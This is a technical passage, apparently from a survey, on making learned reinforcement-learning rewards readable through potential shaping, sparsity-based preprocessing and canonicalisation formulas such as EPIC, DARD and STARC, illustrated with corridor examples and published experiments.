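| Prohibition | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Even mixture | 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Smooth | 0, 0, 0.526, 0.526 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Every cost function separates the disguised rewards from the readable ones by a wide margin. The sparsity costs differ little among the readable forms. The smooth form has a sum of sizes only 5% higher than the prize form, although it reads quite differently, as a preference for being on the right side of the corridor.

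When several forms tie for the lowest cost, the starting point determines which one the search finds. With the absolute cost and very small steps, a search from the disguised rewards ends at the prohibition. A search from the original rewards stays at the prize, which already has the lowest cost. Two inspectors who start from equivalent learned rewards can therefore see different simplified rewards.

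The logarithmic cost is also harder to minimize. With a table of potentials, the absolute cost is convex, so it has no dips other than the lowest one, and a search with suitably shrinking steps reaches the minimum. The logarithmic cost can have several dips. In the corridor, one of them is a reward of 1.11 for the move from 3 to 2 and 0 for the rest. Its cost is 0.75 instead of 0.69, but every small change to the reward raises the cost, so a search can end there. An inspector can run the search from several random starting potentials and keep the result with the lowest cost.

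### Which transitions go into the average?

Both costs are averages over the distribution D, and the choice of D can change which reward the search selects. In grids, Jenner and Gleave weight every possible transition equally. In continuous control tasks, where listing every transition is impossible, they sample transitions from the same distribution they use for the display.

Suppose the corridor sample comes from the imperfect expert of the previous section, who goes right from state 2 about 73% of the time. Each of the two moves on the right side makes up 36.5% of the sample, and each of the two on the left 13.5%. This breaks the tie between the prize and the prohibition in favour of the prohibition. The prize now has an average cost of 0.365 and the prohibition only 0.135, because its reward of −1 falls on a move that the expert seldom makes.

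An expert who always goes right creates a worse problem, because the sample then contains only the moves 2→3 and 3→2. Subtracting the expert's future return as a potential, with Φ(2) = 5.26 and Φ(3) = 4.74, would change the original rewards for both moves to 0. The cost would then be 0, the lowest possible, and a graph of the expert's run would show a flat line. The information about the objective would move to the left side of the corridor, where going left and coming back would earn −1, but neither the sample nor the graph includes that side.

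The same potential exists in any deterministic environment if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The expert's return from a state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so shaping with that return cancels every reward on the expert's path. Jenner and Gleave plot their continuous task along expert trajectories, so this could happen there too, although a small network or a linear function may be unable to represent the expert's return closely enough to cancel the rewards completely. Also sampling and displaying transitions that the expert avoids would guard against this.

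### Designing a sparse reward from the start

An engineer who already knows the objective can design a readable reward function instead of simplifying a learned one. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called ExpRD. In its setup, a teacher knows the original reward function, which is non-zero only in goal states, and has already worked out the optimal policies. The teacher wants a new reward function that helps an agent learn faster. The new function should also be sparse, which the paper uses as a proxy for being easy to interpret. One intended use is educational games, where the learner is a person.

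These two aims conflict. To make learning as fast as possible, the teacher can use potential shaping with the best achievable return from each state as the potential. The best action in every state then also has the best immediate reward. In the corridor, this produces the prohibition, −1 for 2→1 and 0 elsewhere. This reward is sparse only because the corridor has just one bad move. In a building with several rooms, nearly every state has a bad move, so nearly every state has a nonzero reward.

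For this reason, Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), rates potential-based methods as preserving the right behaviour and speeding up learning but failing on interpretability. That rating fits the potentials engineers add to help an agent, but not the whole equivalence class, which includes the sparse original reward as well as its dense, shaped versions. Jenner and Gleave instead use shaping to remove what such potentials add.

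ExpRD lets the teacher place rewards on at most B states besides the goals. Under the new rewards, the long-run return of a chosen optimal action in each state must exceed that of every non-optimal action by at least the smallest such gap in that state under the original rewards. Any policy that is optimal under the new rewards is then optimal under the old ones. The reverse need not hold, because an action that tied for best under the old rewards may not be optimal under the new ones. Devidze and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than the one shaping gives.

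ExpRD searches the reward functions that meet the condition for the one most helpful to a short-sighted agent. For each of several horizons, from 1 to 32 steps in the experiments, it compares the optimal action's return over that many steps with the return of each non-optimal action. It lowers the score wherever the gap is smaller than the true long-run gap, then adds up the results across horizons. Once the B states are fixed, finding the best rewards for them is a concave problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. The algorithm chooses the states one at a time, each time adding the one that improves the score most.

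Devidze and colleagues tested this in a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. When they assigned rewards of +1 and −1 to five states by hand, the agent learned a poor route, the same kind of error as the circling bicycle. The error disappeared when ExpRD set the rewards for the same five states. ExpRD did about as well with only three states, which it chose itself. In another task, set on a line, the agent had to fetch a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn from the original sparse reward, but it learned from both an ExpRD reward limited to five states and a potential-shaped version of the original.

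The original reward and its shaped version have the same optimal policies, but the agent learned from only one of them. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that this limits their method, because shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent trained on the learned reward may not end up with the same policy as one trained on the simplified reward. Someone who simplifies a reward for reading should still train the agent on whichever version trains it best, and should remember that imperfect training may favour behaviour that the simplified reward does not explain.

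ExpRD cannot replace preprocessing because it needs the environment's probabilities and the optimal policies as inputs, and someone inspecting a learned reward often has neither. Preprocessing needs only sample transitions and the learned reward's values on them.

*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) presents a later version that designs a new reward function in each round of training to suit the agent's current policy. It also allows structures other than sparsity, such as rewards arranged in a decision tree. But a person who wants to understand the agent's objective must then read a series of reward functions, each designed to correct the agent's weaknesses at the time.

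### Fewest changes, fewest features, fewest nodes

Other researchers also minimise a cost over equivalent rewards, but use a different cost. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ambiguity much like the corridor's, where someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the reward can change over time, as when an agent explores, gets thirsty and then heads home. The expert gets a bonus for acting randomly, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's work, so the rewards that explain the behaviour differ only by shaping, with a potential that may change at each step. Shehab and colleagues look for the one of these rewards that changes least often.

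Gradient descent has trouble minimizing the number of changes in the reward, for the same reason it has trouble minimizing the number of non-zero rewards. Shehab and colleagues instead use an exact algorithm that works backwards from the last time step. It finds the longest stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain, then begins another where that one ends, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. They prove that no other solution has fewer changes and that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

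In a grid of 25 cells where the true reward changed five times over 50 steps, the algorithm found all five changes when it had the expert's exact policy. When it had only demonstrations, it had to allow for errors in the estimated policy, so it accepted any reward that fitted within the margin of error. It still found all five changes from 8 million demonstrations, but it found an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the method gives a simpler explanation when the data are uncertain. But it can also mislead an inspector, because a reward with one change looks clear and stable, and the inspector can't tell from it that four more changes were missed for lack of data. Preprocessing by potential shaping has no such margin, so it never discards part of the learned reward to make the rest look simpler.

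Shehab and colleagues' other measure of complexity is the number of features. A feature is a fixed pattern of rewards, and the reward at each time is a weighted sum of features. Minimising their number exactly is difficult, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a convex substitute, much as Jenner and Gleave replace the count of non-zero rewards with the sum of their absolute values. In a grid where the true reward combined preferences for a home cell and a water cell, the method recovered both patterns. The recovered reward also led to nearly optimal behaviour after walls or sticky cells were added to the grid.

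Some objectives depend on what the agent has already done, and a *reward machine* can express them compactly. It is a diagram of nodes connected by arrows. The agent moves between nodes as it makes progress, and its reward depends on the current node. For a robot that has to patrol rooms A, B, C and D in order, each node records which room comes next. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same observable behaviour, and they look for the one with the fewest nodes. If the robot acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. The algorithm turns every such pair of histories into a logical constraint and uses a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Given the policy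 for long enough histories, it provably recovers a machine equivalent to the true one. This method needs to know which room each location belongs to. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) looks for the smallest machine without those labels.

A reward function can also be short when written as a formula or computer program. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes methods that infer reward formulas with a few arithmetic operators, or reward programs, from expert data. It notes that a suitable program is hard to find unless someone supplies an outline first. Reward programs can also be hard to interpret. Eureka (2023) uses a language model to write reward functions and improves them based on how well agents perform, and *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes the results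 as effective but lacking interpretability.

Most of these methods impose a simple form while the reward is being learned. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cautions that such restrictions, for example to decision trees, can make the learned reward perform worse. Fitting a tree to a neural network afterwards avoids this problem, but Jenner and Gleave object that the tree will usually not be equivalent to the network. The tree may leave out the error that the inspector is looking for.

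## Can a representative be picked by formula instead?

When several simplified forms tie for the lowest cost, the one a search finds depends on where the search starts. A *canonicalisation* removes this dependence. It is a fixed formula that maps every member of an equivalence class to the same representative.

Researchers developed most of these formulas to measure the distance between two reward functions. Applying the formula to both before comparing them removes harmless differences, such as shaping. Nobody has to read the resulting numbers to make the comparison, and the formulas differ widely in how readable those numbers are.

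### Averaging the shaping away

The distance measure of Gleave and colleagues has the name EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step replaces a reward function R by the *canonically shaped reward*

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here S and S' are independent draws from a fixed distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. The formula takes the reward of a transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state the agent enters, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the state it came from. The last term subtracts the same constant from every transition's reward.

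Shaping cancels because it also changes the averages. If someone raises the potential of state s by 1, the reward for any transition from s to another state falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s falls too, so subtracting it cancels the change. The potential of s' cancels in the same way. The correction is itself a shaping term, so the canonical reward stays in the same equivalence class as the original. EPIC then measures how strongly the two canonical rewards correlate across a sample of transitions, so the distance doesn't depend on the rewards' scale.

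In the corridor, the averages cover all nine pairs of states, but only four of those pairs are possible moves. EPIC therefore needs a reward for jumping from 1 to 3 or for standing still. Gleave and colleagues accept this deliberately because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. But the learned reward for such a transition can be almost anything. Suppose it is 0 for all five impossible pairs and the three states have equal weight. The original corridor rewards then become 0.2, −0.433, 0.567 and 0.2 for the moves 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 and 3→2. If the learned reward for the jump from 1 to 3 is 9 instead, they become −3.7, 1.367, −0.333 and −0.7. Going right from state 2 is the better choice under both versions, but the only positive reward in the second is for going left. The canonical reward for 1→2 has moved by 3.9, the largest shift that a theorem in the EPIC paper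 allows for a change of this size. The theorem is a reason to spread the weight over many states, so that no single transition has much effect.

A learned reward for a home robot teleporting across a room is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, because the training data contain nothing like it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give this example and propose a distance called DARD that uses a model of the environment. Its formula looks almost the same:

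R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

The difference is that the formula now draws S' from the states the agent could reach from s, and S'' from those it could reach from s'. If the available moves are equally likely, the corridor rewards become 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, whether the formula starts from the original reward or the disguised version.

DARD gives a tidy result, but it is unsafe for inspecting the learned reward. Its last term depends on s and s' jointly, which a shaping term cannot do. Jenner and colleagues object that the output can therefore belong to a different shaping class from the input. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the output always ranks policies in the same order as the input.

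Adding a fourth state at the right end of the corridor can make DARD's output misleading. The last term for the move 2→3 combines a neighbour of 2 with a neighbour of 3, and if the two are drawn independently, one combination is a jump from 1 to 4. Suppose the learned reward is 10 for that jump, 1 for moving from 2 to 3, and 0 for everything else. DARD changes the reward for 2→3 to −1.75, and the best move from state 2 becomes left. An inspector would conclude that the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, when the formula introduced the error. Even if the reward for the jump is 0, the number that shaping cannot change rises from 1 to about 1.2.

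Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that the last term uses some unrealistic transitions. They found learned rewards fairly insensitive to this in practice. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. These results support using DARD as a distance, which can tolerate a small distortion that affects both reward functions alike. That tolerance doesn't help a person reading a single reward, because there is no second reward to compare it with.

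### The smallest sum of squares

Jenner and colleagues use only possible transitions and never leave the class. They treat reward as something that flows along the moves between states. The *divergence* of a reward function at a state s is

(total reward on moves out of s) − γ × (total reward on moves into s).

The full definition gives each transition and each state a positive weight. With equal weights, the original corridor rewards have divergence 0 at state 1, 1 at state 2 and −0.9 at state 3. Every shaping class contains exactly one reward function whose divergence is 0 at every state, and that function is the representative.

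We find it by writing the learned reward R as R' plus a shaping term, where R' has zero divergence. This gives one linear equation per state for the potentials. If γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop, the equations have exactly one solution. In the corridor, the rewards in R' are −0.249, −0.276, 0.276 and 0.249. At state 1, for example, the outgoing reward is −0.249 and the discounted incoming reward is 0.9 × (−0.276), which is also −0.249.

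The two parts of R are orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply them transition by transition and add up the products, the total is 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, their sums of squares therefore add up to that of R. The disguised corridor rewards have a sum of squares of 100.5, and all but 0.276 of that comes from shaping. Every other member of the class is R' plus some shaping, so the divergence-free reward R' has the smallest sum of squares in its class.

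If Jenner and Gleave's search from the previous section used the square of each reward as its cost, and the potential could take any value in each state, the search would approach the same reward as this formula. The starting potential would not matter, because a squared cost has a single lowest point.

The sum of squares is a poor measure of readability, though. Splitting a reward of 1 into ten rewards of 0.1 leaves the sum of absolute values at 1 but cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1, so minimising squares favours many small rewards over one large one. In a five-state corridor, for example, a reward function might give 1 for the move from state 4 to state 5 and 0 for the other seven possible moves. The divergence-free version gives all eight moves a non-zero reward: 0.41 for 4→5, 0.37 for 5→4, and between −0.10 and −0.17 for the other six. A reader could still guess that the right end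 is good, but could no longer see that the original function rewarded only one move.

### Measuring each action against a reference policy

The formulas so far deal only with shaping. *STARC* requires more of a canonicalisation. Its formula must be linear, it may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and it must give two reward functions the same output exactly when they differ by those two changes. The simplest formula to meet these conditions is *value-adjusted levelling*. Pick any policy π, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. The new reward is

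E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is the random next state. This is the expected return of taking action a once and then following π, minus the expected return of following π from the start. A positive number means that the action is better than what π does on average.

For a policy that goes left or right from state 2 with equal probability, V is 2.63 in state 2 and 2.37 in the other two states. The rewards become 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 0. In general, if the policy goes right with probability p, the reward is −p for 2→1 and 1 − p for 2→3. Always going left gives the single prize for 2→3, always going right gives the prohibition on 2→1, and the policies in between give all the mixtures. The formula therefore produces all the forms that tied for the lowest absolute sparsity cost, each from a different reference policy.

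In the five-state corridor the choice of reference policy matters more:

- Always left: the original reward, with 1 for the move 4→5 and 0 elsewhere.
- Always right: penalties of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for going left from states 2, 3 and 4.
- Equal chances: non-zero rewards on six moves, which favour going right more strongly the closer the agent is to the end.

From the last two versions, a reader can see what to do in each state, but not that only one move is worth anything. Whoever picks the reference policy must either know in advance which one will make the reward simple or try several.

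The number of states limits how many zeros any formula can guarantee. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function averaged over next states has 400 values, one for each state-action pair. Shaping can remove 100 of them, one for each state, leaving 300. *STARC* gives this remainder in general as the number of states times one less than the number of actions. A reference policy that always takes the same action in a given state makes the reward for that action 0, which guarantees 100 zeros. For a reward function with no special structure, no potential can produce more, so further zeros appear only if the objective is simple.

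Levelling also has a drawback for readers that doesn't matter when measuring distances. It averages over next states, so it hides which outcomes of an action matter, such as the ball-throwing robot's hits. Skalse and colleagues tested a variant without this averaging, R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s'), which removes only the shaping and would still distinguish hits from misses.

*STARC* also defines a *minimal* canonicalisation, whose output is the smallest in its class under a chosen measure of size. If that measure is a weighted sum of squares, exactly one minimal canonicalisation exists, and in the corridor it gives the divergence-free numbers. For other measures, Skalse and colleagues leave open whether one exists and whether it is unique. The corridor shows that it need not be unique for the sum of absolute values, because the prize, the prohibition and every mixture of them all have size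 1, and a linear formula can produce any of them. Using squares prevents such ties but spreads the reward out.

### Formulas that start from the expert's behaviour

Two recent formulas start from demonstrations. Both require the discount factor and assume an expert who gets a bonus for acting randomly. The *temperature* is the number that multiplies this bonus. At temperature 1, the expert is the one in the corridor who goes right 73% of the time from state 2.

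*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as the representative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic. The paper sets the temperature to 1 because behaviour alone cannot separate it from the reward's scale. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and that every action's probability stays above some positive minimum, since the logarithm would otherwise fall without limit.

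The purpose is to compare policies without deciding what the true reward is. Under the log-policy reward, always going right from state 2 has a return of −1.65, and always going left has a return of −6.91. The difference is 5.26, the same as under the original reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this holds for any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor match those the expert faced.

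The paper also offers a way to specify a more informative representative. The analyst fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy, for instance by giving one action a reward of 0 in every state. When the fixed average is 0, the formula is the same as value-adjusted levelling. Economists use this kind of rule to model repeated choices, and they may have a reason for the action they pick. Doing nothing, for example, often brings no immediate gain or loss. An inspector with similar knowledge could pick a reference action for reasons unrelated to how the output looks.

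Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the log-policy reward, multiplied by a known temperature. They then pick the reward in its class with the smallest weighted sum of squares, where the weight on each state and action is how often the expert visits it in the long run. With these weights the minimum is unique. For the 73% expert, this gives corridor rewards of −0.364, −0.404, 0.149 and 0.134.

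The weights put the large rewards on moves the expert avoids, because a large reward there adds little to the weighted total. Suppose the expert goes right 99% of the time, with the temperature lowered to keep the difference between the two trips at 1. The rewards are then about 0.005 on the right side and about −0.5 on the left. A graph of the rewards along the expert's run would look almost flat, as it would with a sparse search that samples only the expert's moves.

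The formula's strength is that its error can be bounded when data are limited. The procedure estimates the expert's policy and then projects its logarithm onto the divergence-free part of the class. Projection cannot increase the error, so Belomestny and colleagues can bound the error of the reward by the error of the policy estimate. How fast that error falls as demonstrations are added depends on the number of state dimensions and on how smoothly the expert's preferences vary with the state. With 12 dimensions and moderate smoothness (two derivatives), halving the squared error requires about 16 times as many demonstrations. They also prove that, once the shaping is fixed, no other method can learn such rewards at a substantially faster rate.

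### One answer or a readable one

Every row below describes the same objective, going right from state 2, with the same difference of 1 between the two round trips.

| Formula | Rewards for 1→2, 2→1, 2→3, 3→2 | Non-zero rewards | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, if impossible moves earn 0 | 0.2, −0.433, 0.567, 0.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| EPIC, no rewards for impossible moves | cannot be computed | – | – | – |
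| DARD, equal chances | 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Divergence-free, equal weights | −0.249, −0.276, 0.276, 0.249 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| Least squares, weighted by the 73% expert | −0.364, −0.404, 0.149, 0.134 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| Value-adjusted levelling, equal chances | 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value-adjusted levelling, always left | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-policy, temperature 1 | 0, −1.313, −0.313, 0 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.82 |

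The forms with the smallest sums of squares have no zeros, and the single prize has nearly four times the minimum. The table also shows that a formula gives reproducible results only once its settings are fixed. Two inspectors who use levelling with different reference policies will see different rewards, but they can agree on the policy beforehand.

Once they have agreed, linearity makes comparison simple. They can canonicalise two learned rewards and subtract one from the other to see where the objectives differ. Subtracting sparse forms could show a difference where there is none, because one search may have returned the prize and the other the prohibition.

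The evidence that canonicalisation helps with comparison comes mostly from small environments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, small enough for a computer to apply the formulas exactly. They checked how well each distance correlated with *regret*, the return lost by optimising one reward when the other is the true one. When all three methods measured size the same way, the correlation was 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

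In larger environments, levelling has to estimate the values from samples, so equivalent rewards no longer get exactly the same representative. The same paper tried levelling on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. It was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, and Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise that adds up instead of cancelling. This is acceptable for ranking several learned rewards, but someone reading the estimated reward itself cannot tell which of its features are noise.

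Formulas and search can also be combined. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their EPIC distance and applying interpretability tools to one member of each group. An inspector could search for the sparsest form of that member and read only that. The findings carry over to the rest of the group only if the distances are very small, because the guaranteed upper bound on regret is at least 160 times the distance times the size of the reward when γ is 0.9, and the distance never exceeds 1.

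## What happened when the method was tried?

Jenner and Gleave tested preprocessing on two small grids and a simulated car. In both settings, they disguised simple rewards with shaping, so they knew what a good result would look like. They also tested rewards learned with AIRL and DRLHP in the grids, and with DRLHP alone for the car.

### Disguised rewards in a grid

Both grids are 10 by 10, which gives about 460 possible transitions (100 ways to stay put and 360 moves between neighbouring squares), few enough to show in one picture. In each square, a coloured circle shows the reward for staying there, and four triangles show the rewards for leaving in each direction, also by colour. In the Goal grid, the reward is 1 on the top right square and 0 everywhere else. In the Path grid, the reward encourages the agent to follow a diagonal path to the goal, so it is not sparse.

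Jenner and Gleave disguised each reward with three potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of steps along rows and columns), the negative of that distance, and random numbers. If γ is 0.9, as in the corridor, then on a square 10 steps from the goal the distance potential adds 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 to the reward for a step closer and 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1 to the reward for a step away. In the picture, moving toward the goal then looks penalized, although the best policy still heads there. The negative distance adds 1.9 and 0.1 instead, so an ordinary step closer from that square gains more than the prize is worth.

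Preprocessing turned each disguised Goal reward into something close to the original and left the undisguised reward largely unchanged. It also recovered the diagonal pattern in the Path grid, which is a harder test of the cost function because the original Path reward has a fairly high sparsity cost. Its shaped versions have even higher costs, so the search still found something like the original. Using |x| or the logarithm made very little difference, though the logarithmic sparsity cost gave a slightly less symmetric picture on the Path grid.

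Some of this success was guaranteed. The potential was a table with one entry per square, so it could cancel any of the disguises exactly. All the disguised versions of a reward also belong to the same equivalence class, so a perfect search would reach the same lowest cost from every one of them. The similar pictures therefore mainly show that gradient descent worked. In these two grids, the lowest-cost rewards also looked like the ones a person had written, which theory could not guarantee.

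### Learned rewards in the same grids

A learned reward may not be equivalent to any simple reward. To test how well preprocessing works despite this, Jenner and Gleave trained reward functions on synthetic data from both grids. They used AIRL on rollouts of an expert policy and DRLHP on comparisons that a program made using the true reward. Each learned reward was a table with a separate number for every transition.

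The results were much worse for rewards learned with DRLHP and AIRL. The DRLHP rewards looked very noisy even after preprocessing. Preprocessing tended to make the goal square stand out somewhat more, but Jenner and Gleave found neither the original nor the preprocessed version easy to understand. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. AIRL already learns a separate function to absorb shaping, so preprocessing may have had little left to remove.

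So much noise survived partly because there are only 100 potentials to adjust, one per square, but 460 transitions. If the learned reward has an independent random error on each transition, then on average the best choice of potentials cancels only 100/460, or about 22%, of the error's sum of squares.

The corridor is a misleading example here, because shaping can reduce its rewards to a single number. For example, the noisy rewards 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the moves 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 and 3→2 simplify to one reward of 0.81 for moving from 2 to 3. The only trace of the noise is that this reward is no longer 1. In a grid, where the agent has up to five choices in every square, most of the noise stays visible.

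Jenner and Gleave suggest that a wider equivalence class might remove more of the noise, but the result would be less reliable in a changed environment.

### Mountain car

In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The state is the car's position and velocity, which vary continuously, so no picture can include every transition. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time for five episodes in which an expert drove the car.

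They again began with disguised versions of the true reward. In the two tests where the potential was a linear function of the state, preprocessing with the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant added to every step. With a more complex potential, it made the reward much simpler but did not fully recover the true one. The absolute-value costs seemed to do worse than the logarithmic ones in this case.

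The constant is no surprise, because the smoothness cost ignores constants and the sparsity cost favours whichever constant brings the typical reward close to 0. But a constant can matter in a task that ends on success. If every step earns −1, the agent has a reason to finish quickly, and deleting the −1 would remove that reason. Valid shaping compensates by changing the reward on the last step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 on every step is equivalent to 0 on every step except the last, which earns 9. An inspector who sees a flat line at 0 should therefore look closely at how the episode ends.

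Jenner and Gleave then trained two reward functions with DRLHP, using small neural networks instead of tables. A simulated judge compared fragments of driving and made occasional mistakes, at the rate that DRLHP assumes. The judge used the true reward for one function and, for the other, the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. This shaping imitates how people tend to reward partial progress.

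Both learned rewards produced noisy curves, and some noise remained after preprocessing. The processed curves were still significantly simpler, most clearly for the reward learned from the shaped comparisons. Sparsity worked better than smoothness, and the absolute and logarithmic versions gave almost the same results.

The car results are more encouraging than those for learned rewards in the grids, but part of the difference may come from how the car results were displayed. The graphs showed the same kind of transitions that the search used. Jenner and Gleave published no curves for driving unlike the expert's, where the preprocessed reward might be more complicated.

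### Is the leftover noise a real error?

Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left after preprocessing probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. If the learned reward were the true reward plus shaping, some potential would turn it back into the true reward, but the search might miss that potential and leave noise behind. In the runs on true rewards disguised with shaping, the right potential existed by construction, and the search arrived at simple rewards without noise. The same kind of search left noise in the learned rewards, so that noise is probably not shaping.

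The argument is convincing for the grids, where the potential table can represent every possible shaping, but it is weaker for the car. The two linear disguises were easy to undo because a linear potential has only two slopes and a constant to fit. The complex disguise is closer to what a learned reward might contain, and the search did not remove all of the complexity it added, even though the disguised reward was equivalent to the true one. An inspector who sees a slow rise and fall in a preprocessed curve therefore cannot tell whether it is an error in the reward or shaping that the search missed. Jagged noise is easier to attribute to the reward, because none of the disguised true rewards produced it.

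Two further checks would have made the case stronger. One is to add a known amount of noise to a hand-made reward and see how much of the noise remains. Jenner and Gleave mention noise as one of the disturbances for their hand-made rewards, but the published figures show only shaping. The other is to subtract the true reward from the learned one and find the shaping that accounts for as much of the difference as possible. In a grid, the divergence-free formula that Jenner and colleagues published later finds this shaping exactly, if the difference is measured by its sum of squares. The size of the remaining difference is the error.

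A real error may also be harmless, because small random errors can leave the best policy unchanged. Jenner and Gleave did not report how well agents performed when trained on the noisy rewards. They suggest that reward learning algorithms "often converge to models significantly different from the user's intended preferences", but their results show this only for a few reward functions in small environments, not how often it happens elsewhere or how much the differences affect behaviour.

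### How far the results reach

All the results are pictures. The paper gives no numerical score for readability and does not report how far the simplicity cost fell in each run. Jenner and Gleave judged the pictures themselves, and they already knew the true reward, which makes it easier to spot a goal square in a noisy grid. They did not test whether other people could read the simplified rewards.

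The feedback was also cleaner than human feedback, because a program produced all of it, and for the car its mistakes followed the pattern that DRLHP assumes. Human judges make other kinds of mistakes, so rewards learned from their feedback would probably contain more errors that shaping cannot remove. However, Jenner and Gleave describe their cost functions and equivalence class as far from optimal, and regard the results as a lower limit on what preprocessing could achieve. This is plausible for shaped rewards, but better cost functions would help less with the noisy grid rewards, since the noise is not shaping.

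### Later work

As of October 2026, there seem to be no replications of these experiments and no published uses of the code Jenner and Gleave released. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes preprocessing as a way to evaluate reward functions, but it cites only the original paper for the method.

*Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) uses the same kind of search for a different purpose. It also starts from a learned reward, but it looks for the potential that minimizes an upper bound on planning depth, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must look to choose well. In earlier work, this bound correlated strongly with the amount of experience that common training algorithms need. Calculating the bound requires the optimal value function, and anyone who has that function has already solved the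 task. The paper therefore proposes starting with rough estimates of the function and updating the potential as they improve.

A search for low planning depth can pick a different reward from a search for sparsity. In the five-state corridor, an agent in state 2 must look three moves ahead to find the single prize, but it doesn't need to look ahead with the equivalent penalties for going left. That search would therefore favour the penalties.

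Nobody appears to have compared preprocessing directly with another way of explaining rewards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* presents an alternative that shows pairs of trajectories with their rewards. Its test measures how well a neural network, standing in for a person, can predict the learned reward's values after seeing the explanations. The paper compares its methods only with a random baseline, because earlier methods did not fit this test. The test would put preprocessing at a disadvantage, because simplifying a reward deliberately changes its values. A fair comparison would test predictions of which of two policies scores higher under the learned reward, because shaping does not change their order.

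The most detailed later experiments on learned reward functions use other tools and find a kind of error that preprocessing does not address. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) studies neural networks trained to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. The true reward was already sparse, with 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The networks were trained on the true reward for about 900,000 transitions, so a shaped version would not have fit the training data.

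The networks predicted reward accurately on 100,000 transitions kept aside for testing. Always guessing the average reward would give a mean squared error of 0.92. A network trained for 15 passes through the data had an error of 0.046, and one trained for 40 passes had an error of 0.038. Both correspond to a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Filan then edited 16 transitions in which the agent reached the coin, and gave the networks images of random pixels. The table shows the average predictions.

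| Input | Correct reward | Network trained for 15 passes | Network trained for 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the coin, unedited | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Agent and coin both moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the agent, who jumps to it | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Two different random images | 0 | 7.3 | 40.1 |
| The same random image twice | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The network with the lower test error gave higher rewards to random images. Filan also used gradient descent to construct images that the 15-pass network would give a high reward, and its predictions for them ranged from about 200 to 1,200. These images mostly looked random, with some shapes changing from pink to cyan, and did not reveal what the network was computing. Filan then tested whether a linear formula could recover the distance between the agent and the coin from the networks' internal values, and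 found only an imprecise match.

Retraining on such constructed images only partly helped. In the one successful attempt, the predictions for random images fell to about 0, but those for newly constructed images were still about 21, compared with about 100 for images constructed the same way before retraining.

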